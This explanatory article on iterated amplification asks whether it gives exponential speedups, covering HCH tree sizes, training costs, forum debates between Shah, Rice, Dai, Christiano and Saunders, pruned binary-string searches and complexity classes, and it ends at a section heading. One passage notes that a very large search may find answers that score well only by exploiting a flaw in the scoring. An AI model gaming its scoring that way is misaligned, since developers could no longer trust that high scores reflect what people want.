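# Does Iterated Amplification Give Exponential Speedups?

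## How iterated amplification works and what it costs

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI model on questions too hard for any person to answer or grade. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, several copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The developers then train the model to give the combined answer on its own, and repeat the process with the improved model. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, came up with the method, which is also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA).

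Iterated amplification is a response to the lack of a training signal for some tasks. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph, but neither kind of signal is available for comparing designs for a transit system, because people may judge the designs badly and the results of building one take a decade to come in. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed building the missing signal from smaller tasks that people can do. If all goes well, they wrote, training ends with a model that approximates "an exponentially large team of copies of H", where H is the human. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), described test problems on which piecing the answer together by hand would take "exponentially much effort". Whether replacing a team of that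 size with a model that answers quickly gives an exponential speedup depends on how much work the training takes and how much of the team's work a model can learn.

There is little direct evidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists iterated amplification among the techniques that researchers have proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still treats which tasks can be usefully split as an open question.

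### One round, and then several

In an example from Christiano's essay *Capability amplification* (2019), the model, X, cannot determine whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. H instead asks X three easier questions: how to measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), and how much sugar does (2 kilograms). H compares the two amounts and answers that sugar is about six times more soluble. In this step, called amplification, H and several calls to X together do better than a single call to X.

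The next step is distillation. The original question and H's final answer go into a training set, without the three intermediate questions. X then trains on the pair by supervised learning, which adjusts the model to predict the answer from the question. The hope is that after training on many such pairs, X can answer similar comparisons in one call, including ones that H never worked through.

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describe a thought experiment in which a model learns multiplication over several rounds. The model can already add. It learns single-digit products and multiplication by ten, and it learns from demonstrations how to split a product, as in 8 × 17 = 8 × 10 + 8 × 7. In the first round, it solves products that one split reduces to problems it can already solve, then trains on the results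 until it can answer 8 × 17 in a single call. Each later round does the same for products that split into those learned earlier. By the time training reaches 384 × 19, the model can already answer 300 × 19 and 84 × 19 in one call each, so the amplified answer takes two calls and an addition. Expanding the product down to single digits would take many more calls. For some problems, the number of calls in the full expansion grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and the method is meant to avoid ever running that expansion. But Evans and colleagues warn that in general no model can compress an exponential tree of calls into one call, and that a small network fails at large multiplications even when it trains on correct answers.

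A real H would be far too slow to sit through all of this. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model, H′, to imitate what H does: which subquestion to ask next, and what to conclude once the answers are in. Their implementation runs four processes side by side:

1. H works through sampled questions with X's help, and the software stores each transcript (the question, every subquestion with its answer, and H's conclusion).
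2. H′ trains on the transcripts.
3. H′ takes H's seat and, with X's help, produces question-and-answer pairs in bulk.
4. X trains on those pairs.

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only the questions that need no help. X learns to copy those simple answers and becomes a slightly useful assistant, so H can answer slightly harder questions. H′ has to keep learning throughout, because the subanswers it must react to change as X improves. The process runs continuously, so dividing it into "rounds" is an idealisation, but it makes the resources used much easier to count. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* compares this loop to the one behind DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, in which a network learned to pick directly the moves that a 1,600-step search would have chosen.

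### HCH and the size of its tree

If distillation worked perfectly every time, the final X would answer as H would with help from the previous X, which would answer as H would with help from the X before that, and so on. The limit of this recursion is HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH", in which a human answers a question with the help of copies of the same human, each of whom can consult further copies.

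In an interview with Daniel Filan, Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, illustrated the arrangement with the question of where to go on holiday. One copy of the person looks up flight prices, another finds places with a pleasant climate, and another checks whether the passport is in order. Any of them can delegate parts of its task to more copies. Iterated amplification trains models to imitate this tree of copies in stages. The first model learns to imitate a copy doing small tasks. The next learns to imitate the person working with the first model, so it can do the work of a small tree. After enough rounds, one model ideally does the work of the whole tree.

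The size of the tree depends on how many subquestions each person asks (the branching factor, k) and how many levels the splitting continues for (the depth, d). The person at the top consults k copies, who consult k² copies between them, and so on down to the bottom level, where k^d people (the leaves) answer without help. The levels above add comparatively few people. With k = 3, the whole tree has about one and a half times as many people as leaves. A tree that branches fully everywhere therefore has on the order of k^d people, though real trees would be uneven, since some questions need no splitting and others need a lot.

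HCH itself has no bottom level. *Capability amplification* says that the very similar limit of repeated amplification is uncomputable, although it takes only a few lines to define, and that the finite stages before it are "exponentially expensive" to run. The formula counts every place in the tree, even when the same question appears in several places. If subquestions keep recurring (overlapping subquestions), a clerk with a notebook could answer each one once and reuse the answer, which would reduce the total work without any machine learning.

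### Four costs

Talk of efficiency here can refer to any of four costs, and a saving in one may be an expense in another.

Running the explicit tree means computing HCH's answer directly, which takes about k^d leaf answers for every top-level question. Training compute consists of the calls that generate question-and-answer pairs in each round, plus the work of adjusting X and H′ to fit their data. Runtime compute is one call to the finished model. For a network of fixed size and questions of similar length, that call takes about the same compute whether the question sits two levels above the leaves or twenty. Human labour is the splitting of questions and combining of answers that H must do so that H′ has something to imitate.

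Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, similarly distinguished training competitiveness from performance competitiveness. A method can produce an excellent model that nobody can afford to train, so the fact that a model takes little compute to run doesn't show that the method is competitive.

In the 2018 experiments on five small algorithmic tasks, iterated amplification needed far less from the expert than ordinary supervised learning did, but more computing. A short program played the part of H, and training consulted it between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, roughly a thousandth of the tens of millions of labelled examples that supervised learning needed. The computing per question roughly doubled because the system had to generate its own training answers. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more consultations, but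 the explicit tree would still take far more of H's time. At a minute each, 24,000 consultations take 400 hours, while staffing a tree with k = 3 and d = 20 would take about 87 million hours.

We can compare the computation using the same tree, which has 3^20 leaves, or about 3.5 billion. Suppose that training takes twenty rounds, one per level, with 100,000 questions in each, and that every question needs four calls: three to X for the subanswers and one to H′ to split the question and combine the subanswers. (The 2018 implementation called both X and H′ between 3 and 10 times per question, so four is on the low side.) That makes 8 million calls, before counting the training steps. In the 2018 experiments, learning from a pair took about as much computation as producing it. At that rate, the total is equivalent to about 16 million calls, less than 1/200 of the number of leaves.

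| Depth d | Leaves of the explicit tree (3^d) | Calls to generate training data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59,049 | 4 million |
| 15 | 14 million | 6 million |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 8 million |
| 30 | 206 trillion | 12 million |

At depth 10, answering one question with the explicit tree takes much less compute than training a model. Training would still take less compute overall for anyone with a thousand such questions, since a thousand trees have 59 million leaves in total. This saving comes from amortisation, which means doing work once in training that would otherwise be repeated for every question, and it doesn't require an exponential speedup. By depth 30, the gap in compute between the tree and training is too large for amortisation over any realistic number of users to explain.

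The right-hand column grows slowly only because the example holds the number of questions per round at 100,000, which nothing in the method guarantees. If the number started at 100,000 and doubled with every round, twenty rounds would require about 105 billion questions and 420 billion calls, or 120 times the number of leaves in the tree that training was supposed to avoid. The number may have to grow because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, the training questions have to cover the subquestions as well as the questions anyone cares about. If the leaves of a single depth-20 tree are all different questions, 100,000 training questions amount to one for every 35,000 leaves. X can succeed with so small a sample only by learning a rule that also fits the questions it has never seen. Such a rule exists for multiplication, and children learn it at school, but there may be none for an arbitrary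 search through billions of possibilities. The comparison therefore assumes that neither the number of examples per round nor X itself has to grow steeply with difficulty, and the dispute over exponential speedups is about whether this assumption holds.

### What counts as an exponential speedup

Let n be the length of a problem's description. The number of steps needed to solve the problem grows polynomially if it is at most proportional to some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and exponentially if n is in the exponent, as in 2^n. When n goes from 10 to 100, n³ rises from a thousand to a million, while 2^n rises from about a thousand to about 10^30, which is more steps than any computer can perform.

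A tree with k^d leaves grows exponentially with its depth, but not necessarily with the size of the problem. Suppose H cuts a list of a million items in half at each level and asks three questions about halves every time. H reaches single items after twenty levels, so the tree again has 3.5 billion leaves, but that is only about n^1.6 for a list of n items. The tree grows exponentially with the size of the problem when its depth is proportional to n, as it is when each level settles one more letter of an unknown password of n letters.

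Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, which are usually treated as the feasible ones. PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. A program can reuse memory, unlike time, so it can search a huge game tree while storing only the line of play it is examining. EXP contains the problems solvable in exponential time. Each class includes the one before it. Some problems in EXP are provably outside P, and most experts expect that some problems in PSPACE are too.

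Researchers brought these classes into the discussion to measure what the ideal version of a training method could do. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* considers a human who can solve only problems in P, and shows that amplification with messages of polynomial length could give that human correct answers to anything in PSPACE. A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, raises the result to EXP. Both proofs assume that training has produced a perfect model, with no limit on the computation used, so they show which problems the tree can solve but not how much computation it takes to train a model to imitate it.

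Savings differ in how much extra depth they allow for a fixed amount of work. A constant-factor saving divides the work by the same number at every problem size. A thousandfold saving is very useful in practice, but in a tree with k = 3 it allows only about six more levels. A polynomial saving reduces the work to a fixed root of the original amount, or something similar. If the work of searching a tree fell from 3^d to its square root, the same amount of work would reach twice the depth, but the work would still grow exponentially with depth. In *Links, proofs, talks, jokes*, Aaronson contrasts two quantum speedups: Grover's search algorithm, which takes about √n steps instead of n, and the exponential speedup for finding a function's period. For iterated amplification, an exponential speedup means that the total work, including training, grows only polynomially with the size of the problem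 instead of exponentially.

On one view, amplification mainly reduces the data and human effort needed to get models that enough ordinary training would also produce. A more ambitious view is that each round gives X shortcuts that shrink the next round's search, so training can reach depth d without ever doing k^d work. Sceptics answer that hard problems stay hard under any training method, so iterated amplification offers only modest savings unless the problem already had an efficient solution.

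## The view that amplification mainly makes training cheaper

On the forum LessWrong, Issa Rice asked why iterated amplification needs its amplification step. If a model can learn to solve hard problems from the amplified system's answers, Rice asked, why can't it learn from answers a person writes? Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that it could, but that this would be expensive.

Rice's question grew out of a puzzle about the first round. Rice had assumed that a model trained to imitate a person would be about as capable as the person, and then learned that Christiano expected it to be better at some things and worse at others. Rice wanted to know what held the first model back and how later rounds overcame the obstacle. Shah answered with a version of the method that involves no machine learning, in which Shah answers a question after one day's thought, then after two days,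 then four. Some questions that Rice could answer in a day, such as those about Wikipedia's culture, would take Shah much longer. But thirteen doublings give 8,192 days, or about 22 years, which Shah suggested as a possible upper limit on the time needed because Rice had been alive for about that long. Rice replied that a robot that could learn to give Rice's answers by watching 8,192 copies of Shah could surely learn to give them by watching Rice.

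### Better answers and closer copying

Shah replied that developers face a trade-off. They can amplify the system that writes the model's training answers, which improves those answers, or they can use more data and better training techniques to make the model match the existing answers more closely. Shah wrote that the second approach would eventually reach Rice's level, but that alternating between the two would be much more efficient.

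Suppose a person answers 80% of a set of questions correctly, a model trained on 10,000 of the person's answers gets 60% right, and each halving of the gap between them takes four times as much data. Training the model to reach 75% by copying the person more closely then takes 160,000 answers. Alternatively, the person could work with the 60% model, and together they might get 95% right. If a model trained on 10,000 of their joint answers also falls 20 points short of them, it reaches 75% after 20,000 answers in all, an eighth as many. Each joint answer takes more work, because it requires several calls to the model as well as the person's time. But even a perfect copy of the person would get only 80% right.

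The example assumes that the gap stays at 20 points as the answers improve, but the gap may change. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters (students) to imitate other language models (teachers). As the teacher improved, the student's predictions diverged further from the teacher's, and past a certain point a better teacher produced a worse student. Better answers help only while the model can learn to reproduce them, which is a reason to amplify in small steps.

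Their results on computing use fit Shah's answer well. With enough data and computing, distillation could not beat ordinary training. With less computing available, distillation was more efficient, as long as the teacher already existed or had other uses. If developers had to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training was the better choice. In iterated amplification, the teacher consists mostly of the current model, which already exists when each round begins. But the ordinary training in this comparison used billions of words of real text, and Christiano designed iterated amplification for tasks with no such supply of correct answers.

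### More answers or better ones

Rice at first thought that amplification solved a shortage of training examples. Evans and colleagues note that direct imitation fails on hard tasks because people cannot supply large numbers of demonstrations. Rice concluded that people would provide enough easy examples to start with, and an automated system could then produce as many harder ones as training required.

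Shah insisted that the answers also had to be better than the model's own, since otherwise the model would gain nothing from practising on them. For example, the amplified system must write better speeches or play better chess than the model alone. Rice had trouble reconciling this with descriptions in which a human does all the splitting, because a human would be too slow to produce much data. The 2018 implementation largely removes the conflict by using H′ in place of the human, so the amplified system can produce many answers that are better than X's own.

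The claim about cost depends on whether people lack the time or the ability to write the missing answers. If they lack only time, a developer with enough money could hire more people, and amplification saves those wages, but hiring doesn't help if nobody can write the answers.

When correct answers are available, training on them directly is usually easier than using amplification. Evans and colleagues point out that a model that trains on its own answers also trains on its own mistakes. OpenAI therefore said its experiments aimed to match supervised learning with less information, rather than surpass it.

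### Choosing from a fixed set of networks

A more general argument that amplification only makes training cheaper doesn't depend on how good the human's answers are.

1. Developers choose the size and design of a network before they train it. If the network has P adjustable numbers and stores each in b bits, there are at most 2^(Pb) possible versions of it.
2. Any training method ends by selecting one of these versions. Iterated amplification does too: X has the same design after the last round as before the first.
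3. Whatever the final X can do in one call, then, some version in the set could do before anyone split a question. If no version can do the task, more rounds won't help.
4. So amplification can change only which version training finds, and how much it costs to find it.

Developers could use a larger network in later rounds, but they could also train the larger network directly. The argument seems correct but limited. In a loosely parallel result, *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) reports that a language model's gains from training on its own verified outputs stayed within what the original model could reach with enough attempts.

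But finding the right version can be the hard part. Even a network with only 1,000 one-bit parameters has 2^1000 versions, far too many to try one by one. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which a network must follow a number through a chain of 2k lookup tables. The question includes k of the tables, and the network has to learn the other k in training. Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can follow the whole chain in one call if it has log₂k + 1 layers, which is seven layers for k = 64.

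So the right version is in the set, but they also proved that, for a broad class of learning methods that researchers use to model gradient descent (the standard way of adjusting a network), training only on full-length chains requires data or computing that grows exponentially with k. A learner that has worked out only one hidden table still does no better than chance on the final answer, so it gets almost no sign that it is making progress. When the training data also includes chains with one, two, four and more hidden tables, the requirement grows only polynomially with k, whether the shorter chains come first or all the lengths are mixed together.

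Making a network easier to find can therefore save an exponential amount of training. Iterated amplification could plausibly do that here. If the amplified system starts with answers for chains with one hidden table and a rule for joining two chains, it could label chains with two hidden tables, then four, and reach 64 after six doublings.

The easier examples reduce the training needed, though, and they do the same for ordinary supervised learning if someone supplies the answers. In the 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues started both methods on smaller problems because supervised learning also needed them to learn in a reasonable time. Following a chain doesn't require a huge search either, since anyone who knows the hidden tables can work through 64 of them in 128 lookups. The exponential amount of training comes from trying to learn the tables from hard examples alone, so avoiding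 it doesn't show that a network can compress an exponentially large tree into one call.

Intermediate answers can have a similar effect. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves that some otherwise unlearnable problems become learnable when the training data includes the results of their subtasks. The number of subtasks must be polynomial, and each may depend on only a few earlier results. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) notes that such data is hard to obtain, especially at large scale. Amplification is one way to produce it. But in the 2022 proof, the model can use the earlier results as it works, whereas X has to give the final answer in a single call.

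### Mimicry and the single large step

The LessWrong user Chantiel went further than Shah and argued that iterated amplification is no more powerful than mimicry (a model that imitates people). Human researchers build better AI systems, so good imitations of them could do so as well. The imitations could read about iterated amplification and carry it out themselves if it turned out to be the best method, or use another method if that worked better.

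Chantiel also argued that if mimicry alone were insufficient, one amplification step would be enough. A large enough team of imitated people, perhaps 100 or 1,000 top researchers, could solve almost anything that a deeper tree could, and a model could learn from the team's output directly. This would avoid the errors that may build up with repeated distillation.

Another user objected that the argument assumes imitations far better than developers are likely to have. Realistic imitations would be rough, and would behave sensibly only in familiar situations and for short periods. Methods like iterated amplification are largely meant to get something useful out of such imitations. Chantiel accepted that amplification could be valuable when the imitations are especially limited.

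Even with good imitations, the case for a single step depends on how large the team has to be. With 1,000 members and 100,000 training questions, producing the data means running 100 million imitations, which might be feasible. But running the full twenty-level tree from the earlier example for 100,000 questions would take about 350 trillion leaf answers. Training in twenty rounds would take 8 million calls, if 100,000 questions per round are enough. If hard problems need trees of that size, a single step can't replace repeated rounds.

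Chantiel anticipated the problem and proposed training a second model to estimate the team's output without running every member. This is similar to calculating the effects of gravity by treating a large group of particles as one object. The second model could be trained on computations small enough to run in full, but it would then have to generalize to far larger ones. Iterated amplification also tries to get from small computations to large ones, but gradually.

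### When nobody can write the answers

Shah's comparison was about reaching Rice's level, and Rice was available to answer questions. The meaning of "cheaper" is less clear when people can do the task only very rarely or not at all.

Donald Hobson, who also replied to Rice, gave the example of proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took some very able mathematicians a long time. If a model needed 10,000 examples of that difficulty, nobody could provide them. Andrew Wiles worked on the proof for about seven years, and at that rate 10,000 such proofs would take 70,000 years of work. Hobson suggested starting with something like exam questions, then moving on to problems that a reasonably smart person could solve in an hour with the resulting model's help, and repeating. He doubted that people of average mathematical ability could get as far as Fermat's theorem this way. Strictly speaking, direct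 training only takes more work here, but no developer could supply that much.

Direct training suits mathematics relatively well, because a computer can check a formal proof even if nobody can write one. A model could make many attempts and learn from those that pass. But a model that never finds a valid proof gets no positive feedback, so it would probably need to start with easier theorems. Many other tasks have no such checker. OpenAI's example is defending a large computer network. No one can reliably say whether a complete defence plan is right, so ordinary supervised learning has no plans known to be correct to learn from. But a person can split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact, and can judge whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. Amplification makes training possible if the judgements on the pieces can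 be combined into a good judgement on the whole.

Amplification could therefore make a task feasible without exponentially reducing the computation it needs. Evans and colleagues list two ways the method might solve problems that other approaches can't. The first is to distil exponentially large trees into a fast model. The second is to learn from people how to split problems in areas such as common-sense reasoning, where nobody knows how to write the procedure as a program. The second could work even if every tree were small. The model previously lacked a source of answers to learn from, but the set of networks may already have included one that could give those answers.

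Christiano and colleagues expected people's share of the work to stay manageable, because splitting a task with X's help is easier than solving it without that help. Their small tests did show a large saving in labels. The total cost of training was much less certain. A guest post summarising Christiano's scheme said the finished model should be competitive to run, but called the cost of training "a more open question" and did not explore the necessary assumptions. Rice found this odd if efficient training was the main benefit. Shah replied that Christiano did discuss competitiveness, though in scattered posts. Shah thought Christiano would probably consider the method plausibly competitive with reinforcement learning on a fixed reward, since the extra human work could be a small part of the total. Shah also thought it was too early to say how the costs would compare for language models like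 GPT-2, which learn by predicting existing text.

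## The view that repeated rounds bring exponentially large searches within reach

Shah argued that amplification gets a model to Rice's level more efficiently. Christiano hoped for something larger, a model that can do the work of a group of people far too big to assemble. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the trained agent "approximates" an exponentially large team. The quotation marks are theirs, and the qualification matters because X doesn't store the tree or work through it. X may reach its answers in a completely different way, such as by using rules of thumb that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can take much more work than considering them together.

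Finding the shortest path between two points on a graph, one of OpenAI's test tasks, is a simple case where a small procedure can replace a huge tree. Fast direct methods exist, but the researchers pretended not to know them so that they could test whether a model would learn one from the slower process of joining short paths into longer ones. A graph with 64 points has only 4,032 pairs of different start and end points, so an enormous tree of questions about distances must repeat the same questions many times. Christiano and colleagues compare their method to dynamic programming, which avoids this repetition by storing answers in a table, but they use a neural network instead of the table.

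The more ambitious claim is about problems that have no known direct method and whose subquestions mostly differ from one another, such as searching through a vast number of possible solutions.

### Searching a little and imitating the search

Christiano defended this claim in the comments under *Prize for probable problems* (2018), a post offering $10,000 for the best evidence that iterated amplification was doomed. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked whether the method could reproduce creative insight, as when a solution suddenly comes to mind after hours or years of thought. Dai guessed that the brain finds such solutions by searching, guided by concepts and rules of thumb built up over a lifetime. People can't observe most of these in themselves, so H couldn't turn them into subquestions. Without them, H would have to try every possibility, which would take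 exponentially long.

Christiano answered that if an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with rewards for success) could learn to be creative, amplification could too. He said the amplification step could carry out the exponential search, which would give the method the same structure as reinforcement learning. Dai didn't see how this helped, since an exponential search would make the amplification step exponentially slow.

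Christiano replied that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi, faces the same problem, because its search tree is far too large to explore fully. The program explores a small part of the tree, and a network learns to imitate the result in less time, with some loss of accuracy. The next search uses the network at its leaves, so it effectively reaches deeper.

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* describes the two predictions that make this possible. The program predicts which move it will choose after searching, and this directs the search towards promising moves. It also predicts which player will win, so the search can stop partway through a game and use that estimate. Both predictions matter because a typical Go position has about 250 legal moves. Checking every move and every reply to it would already mean looking at 62,500 positions, far more than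 the program's 1,600 search steps allow.

An idealised example shows where an exponential gain could come from. Suppose only three moves are worth considering in each position and the program searches five moves ahead, reaching 3^5 = 243 final positions. A network learns to give the result of this search in one step. If the next search also goes five moves ahead and calls the network at each of the 243 final positions, the result is as good as a ten-move search. By the tenth round, the program is effectively searching 50 moves ahead. Doing that without the network would mean searching to about 7 × 10^23 final positions.

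With perfect imitation and a fixed amount of training per round, repeated rounds would give an exponential speedup. But real imitation is imperfect, so the second search will be better than a five-move search but worse than a true ten-move one. Even a well-trained game network plays much worse without search than with it. Progress can continue as long as each round gains more than imitation loses. The gain can be small. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies of X working together do only 10% better than one copy, X still has something to learn from them.

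The comparison is weaker when there is no reliable way to tell whether an answer is good. In a comment on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Charlie Steiner pointed out that somebody eventually wins a game of Go, even if both players move at random, and that this stops the program's predictions from drifting away from reality. Iterated amplification has no such external result, because H's way of splitting questions and combining answers defines what a good answer is. Another commenter objected that the method is anchored by H's answers at the bottom of the tree, which H gives without help. Steiner accepted this for producing training data, but thought that AlphaGo Zero still had a signal that amplification lacked. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said that this was part of the reason for running the 2018 experiments.

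AlphaZero is therefore better evidence for problems where a program can check a proposed solution than for questions like which transit system to build.

### A search for binary strings

William Saunders, another participant in the prize discussion, described how the rounds might work on a checkable problem, finding a string of 0s and 1s that meets some condition. The amplified system first tries all 2^d0 strings of a short length, d0. A model trains on the results and learns to solve problems of this size faster, perhaps by recognising parts of the search tree that contain nothing useful. In the next round, the amplified system uses the model to skip (prune) such parts early, so it can search strings of a greater length, d1, with less computation than trying all 2^d1 of them. Another model trains on those results, and the process repeats. Saunders argued that if this is efficient enough,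 training a model to handle length d1 can also take less computation than trying all 2^d1 strings.

For 40-bit strings, the full tree has 2^40 leaves, or about 1.1 trillion. Suppose pruning lets the search follow both branches only a fifth of the time and one branch otherwise. It then follows an average of 1.2 branches at each point instead of 2, and reaches 1.2^40 leaves, or about 1,470.

The earlier rounds also require computation. Suppose there are four rounds, for strings of 10, 20, 30 and 40 bits, with 10,000 problems in each. The first round has no trained model to guide it, so the system checks all 1,024 strings for every problem, or about 10 million strings. If pruning works equally well at every later length, the next three rounds check about 400,000, 2.4 million and 15 million strings. The system also uses the model to rate both branches at every point it reaches, which adds about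 174 million model calls. The total is about 200 million operations, not counting the work of adjusting the network. That is less than 1/5,000 of the number of strings in a single full search at 40 bits.

Saunders's condition is easy to meet with pruning this good. But 1.2^d is still exponential, and the saving looks much less impressive for longer strings.

| Length d | Full search (2^d) | 1.2 branches per point (1.2^d) | Polynomial growth (d³) |
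|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 1,470 | 64,000 |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.2 million | 512,000 |
| 160 | 1.5 × 10^48 | 4.7 trillion | 4.1 million |

The pruned search at 152 bits is as large as the full search at 40 bits, so the same amount of work reaches strings 3.8 times as long. This is a polynomial saving. An exponential speedup would need growth like that in the last column. At 40 bits, a search that grows as d³ is slower than the search with 1.2 branches, and it becomes faster only at about 70 bits. We therefore can't tell from good results on short strings which kind of saving a model has achieved.

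A search over 1,470 strings is about as large as a full search over 10.5 bits, so in a 40-bit problem the model has in effect settled the other 29.5. With 1.2 branches at every length, it leaves 21 bits undecided in an 80-bit problem and 42 in a 160-bit problem. For the search to grow as d³ instead, each doubling of the length can add only three undecided bits. The model would then have to settle about 60% of the bits at length 40 and 86% at length 160, so its guidance would need to improve as the problems got harder.

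Pruning can also discard the solution. If the model wrongly rejects the correct branch 1% of the time at each level, the solution survives in about 67% of 40-bit problems but only 20% of 160-bit problems. The system could return to rejected branches if it finds no solution, but the extra search reduces the speedup.

### Shortcuts that the model can't inspect

The calculation assumes that what a model learns from short strings helps with longer ones. Dai doubted this and gave an example in which the task is to find a string s for which F(s, t) = 1, where F is a fixed test and t is an input that changes from one problem to the next. Training on strings of length d0 teaches the model that the first bit of s is almost always the parity of t (whether t contains an odd or even number of 1s). This halves the search, so if d0 is 10, the model has 512 strings to try instead of 1,024.

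Now the system has to solve a problem with 11 bits. It assigns one copy of the model to find a solution starting with 0 and another to find one starting with 1. But both subproblems already specify the first bit, which is the only one the shortcut predicts. Each copy still has ten unknown bits and no useful rule for them, so together they search all 2,048 strings. The shortcut could have shown which half to search, but the coordinating copy can't state the rule about parity or deliberately apply it, because it has no introspective access to what it has learned.

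This rule would at most halve the work. The difficulty is more serious if it also affects stronger shortcuts. The system could run the full search at 11 bits and train a new model on the results, but the same problem would recur at 12. If what the model learns at one length doesn't help at the next, each additional bit doubles the computation needed to produce training data, and the rounds don't reduce the work of reaching longer strings.

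Saunders suggested also asking how likely a search from a given partial solution is to succeed. A model can learn to estimate this without being able to explain its estimates. In Dai's example, the coordinating copy would ask for one estimate for strings starting with 0 and another for strings starting with 1, then search the more promising half first. If the parity rule holds 95% of the time and searching either half takes 1,024 checks, the system needs to search the second half in only one problem out of 20, so the average falls from 2,048 checks to about 1,075. Saunders compared these estimates to the predictions that guide a game program towards the best moves.

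When the parity rule fails, however, the system still searches everything. Saunders acknowledged that the change improves the average case but not the worst case. That may be enough if the problems people care about resemble the training problems, but the average improvement may not hold for problems that differ from them.

Dai replied that the fix works only for shortcuts whose form developers know in advance. The model might instead have learned to run an algorithm G that takes t and produces a list of guesses for s, which it then checks in order. Asking how promising each branch looks may not bring out that knowledge.

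One of Saunders's two answers was that the system only needs to carry over enough shortcuts to keep increasing the depth of the search, not all of them. A small set of general questions might capture part of the value of G. The original AlphaGo learned to predict moves from human games, and it could guide its search well without learning every heuristic the experts used.

The other answer was that a model that can run G on short problems may also be able to run it on longer ones. Saunders noted that simple deep reinforcement learning methods were bad at this kind of generalisation, and mentioned Neural Turing Machines, which are networks with a separate memory, as an attempt to do better. He wasn't sure that these answers fully solved the problem, or that Christiano would give the same ones.

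Amplification is useful in fewer cases if it relies on the model to generalise. If a model trained on 10-bit problems can already solve 40-bit ones, the rounds in between are unnecessary, and if it can't solve even 11-bit ones, the rounds don't help. Amplification is most useful when the model can solve problems slightly larger than those it was trained on, with some mistakes. A search can then correct those mistakes and provide better training data for the next round. The speedup depends on how much larger the problems can get each round and how much searching the corrections take.

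Saunders thought it would be worth finding a concrete problem that people can solve but where heuristics for small cases don't carry over to large ones. He therefore excluded searching for a string that produces a given output from a cryptographic hash function. Such a function scrambles its input so thoroughly that easier cases would probably teach a model nothing useful, but people can't solve that problem either.

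### Matching reinforcement learning

Christiano's goal was narrower than solving every exponentially large search. He wrote that "if an RL agent can't solve a task," he was fine with amplification failing at it too. *Prize for probable problems* describes the long-term goal as finding, for each powerful AI technique, a version that is aligned (one that tries to do what people want) and works nearly as well. At the time, Christiano was trying to match two kinds of reinforcement learning: model-free methods, which learn how to act without predicting the results, and methods like AlphaZero's, which plan ahead. He expected these to be the most likely forms of powerful AI in the short term, and especially hard to align.

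With this target, the size of any speedup depends on what reinforcement learning can do. If reinforcement learning finds a way through an exponentially large search, amplification should find one using similar resources. Christiano wanted the extra resources needed for alignment to shrink towards zero as a proportion of the total as AI systems became more complex. He would be pessimistic if alignment added one or ten times the resources the unaligned system used, and would count it as doom if the added amount grew faster than the unaligned system's own use. Amplification could meet this standard without being exponentially faster than existing methods, since it only needs to keep up with reinforcement learning.

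Safety requirements make it harder for amplification to keep up with other methods. Christiano thought amplification could clearly match reinforcement learning if one ignored alignment, and that the hard part was searching without introducing harmful optimisation. A very large search may find an answer that scores well only because it exploits a flaw in the scoring. Saunders understood the plan as using whatever search heuristics people can describe, then limiting the size of the search and accepting somewhat worse solutions. Dai worried that a system with these limits would lose to one whose developers were not concerned about safety. They might, for example, use reinforcement learning to train an AI in increasingly complex virtual environments, where it could develop its own concepts and heuristics.

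Dai also questioned whether "matching reinforcement learning" was a well-defined target. A capable agent trained this way would presumably learn to reason with symbols and run arbitrary computations, either inside its network or on an attached computer. It could then imitate any other AI design, or modify itself into one, so competing with reinforcement learning would mean competing with every kind of AI. Dai couldn't see a clear line between an agent using thinking it has learned and an agent running a different AI technique.

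Christiano wanted an aligned version of the optimisation that the training algorithm performs. He left out whatever else the trained agent might later decide to do, such as using an external tool. He considered a problem outside the scope of his work if it would also arise with a trustworthy human, a very smart human or a large group of humans in place of the AI. Dai answered that "RL agent" must then refer to specific designs, since nobody knows of a task that reinforcement learning agents in general can't solve.

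The line drawn by Christiano's definition is hard to apply to the string problem. Suppose training gives an agent a rule that cuts a 40-bit search from 1.1 trillion strings to a few thousand. Amplification is supposed to match that saving. Suppose instead the agent learns to write programs, and later writes one that makes the same cut. The saving is just as large, but under the definition amplification may not have to match it, because the agent found the shortcut itself after training.

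## The view that computational hardness leaves only modest gains

An exponential speedup requires the problem to have a shortcut, whether training finds it or the trained agent finds it later. Sceptics think many hard problems have none. On their view, a problem that needs exponentially many steps needs them under any training method. Iterated amplification can reduce the work somewhat, but the work will still grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

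Hubinger's two theorems connect amplification with PSPACE and even with EXP, which seems to count against this view, but they depend on an unusual definition.

### What "accesses" means

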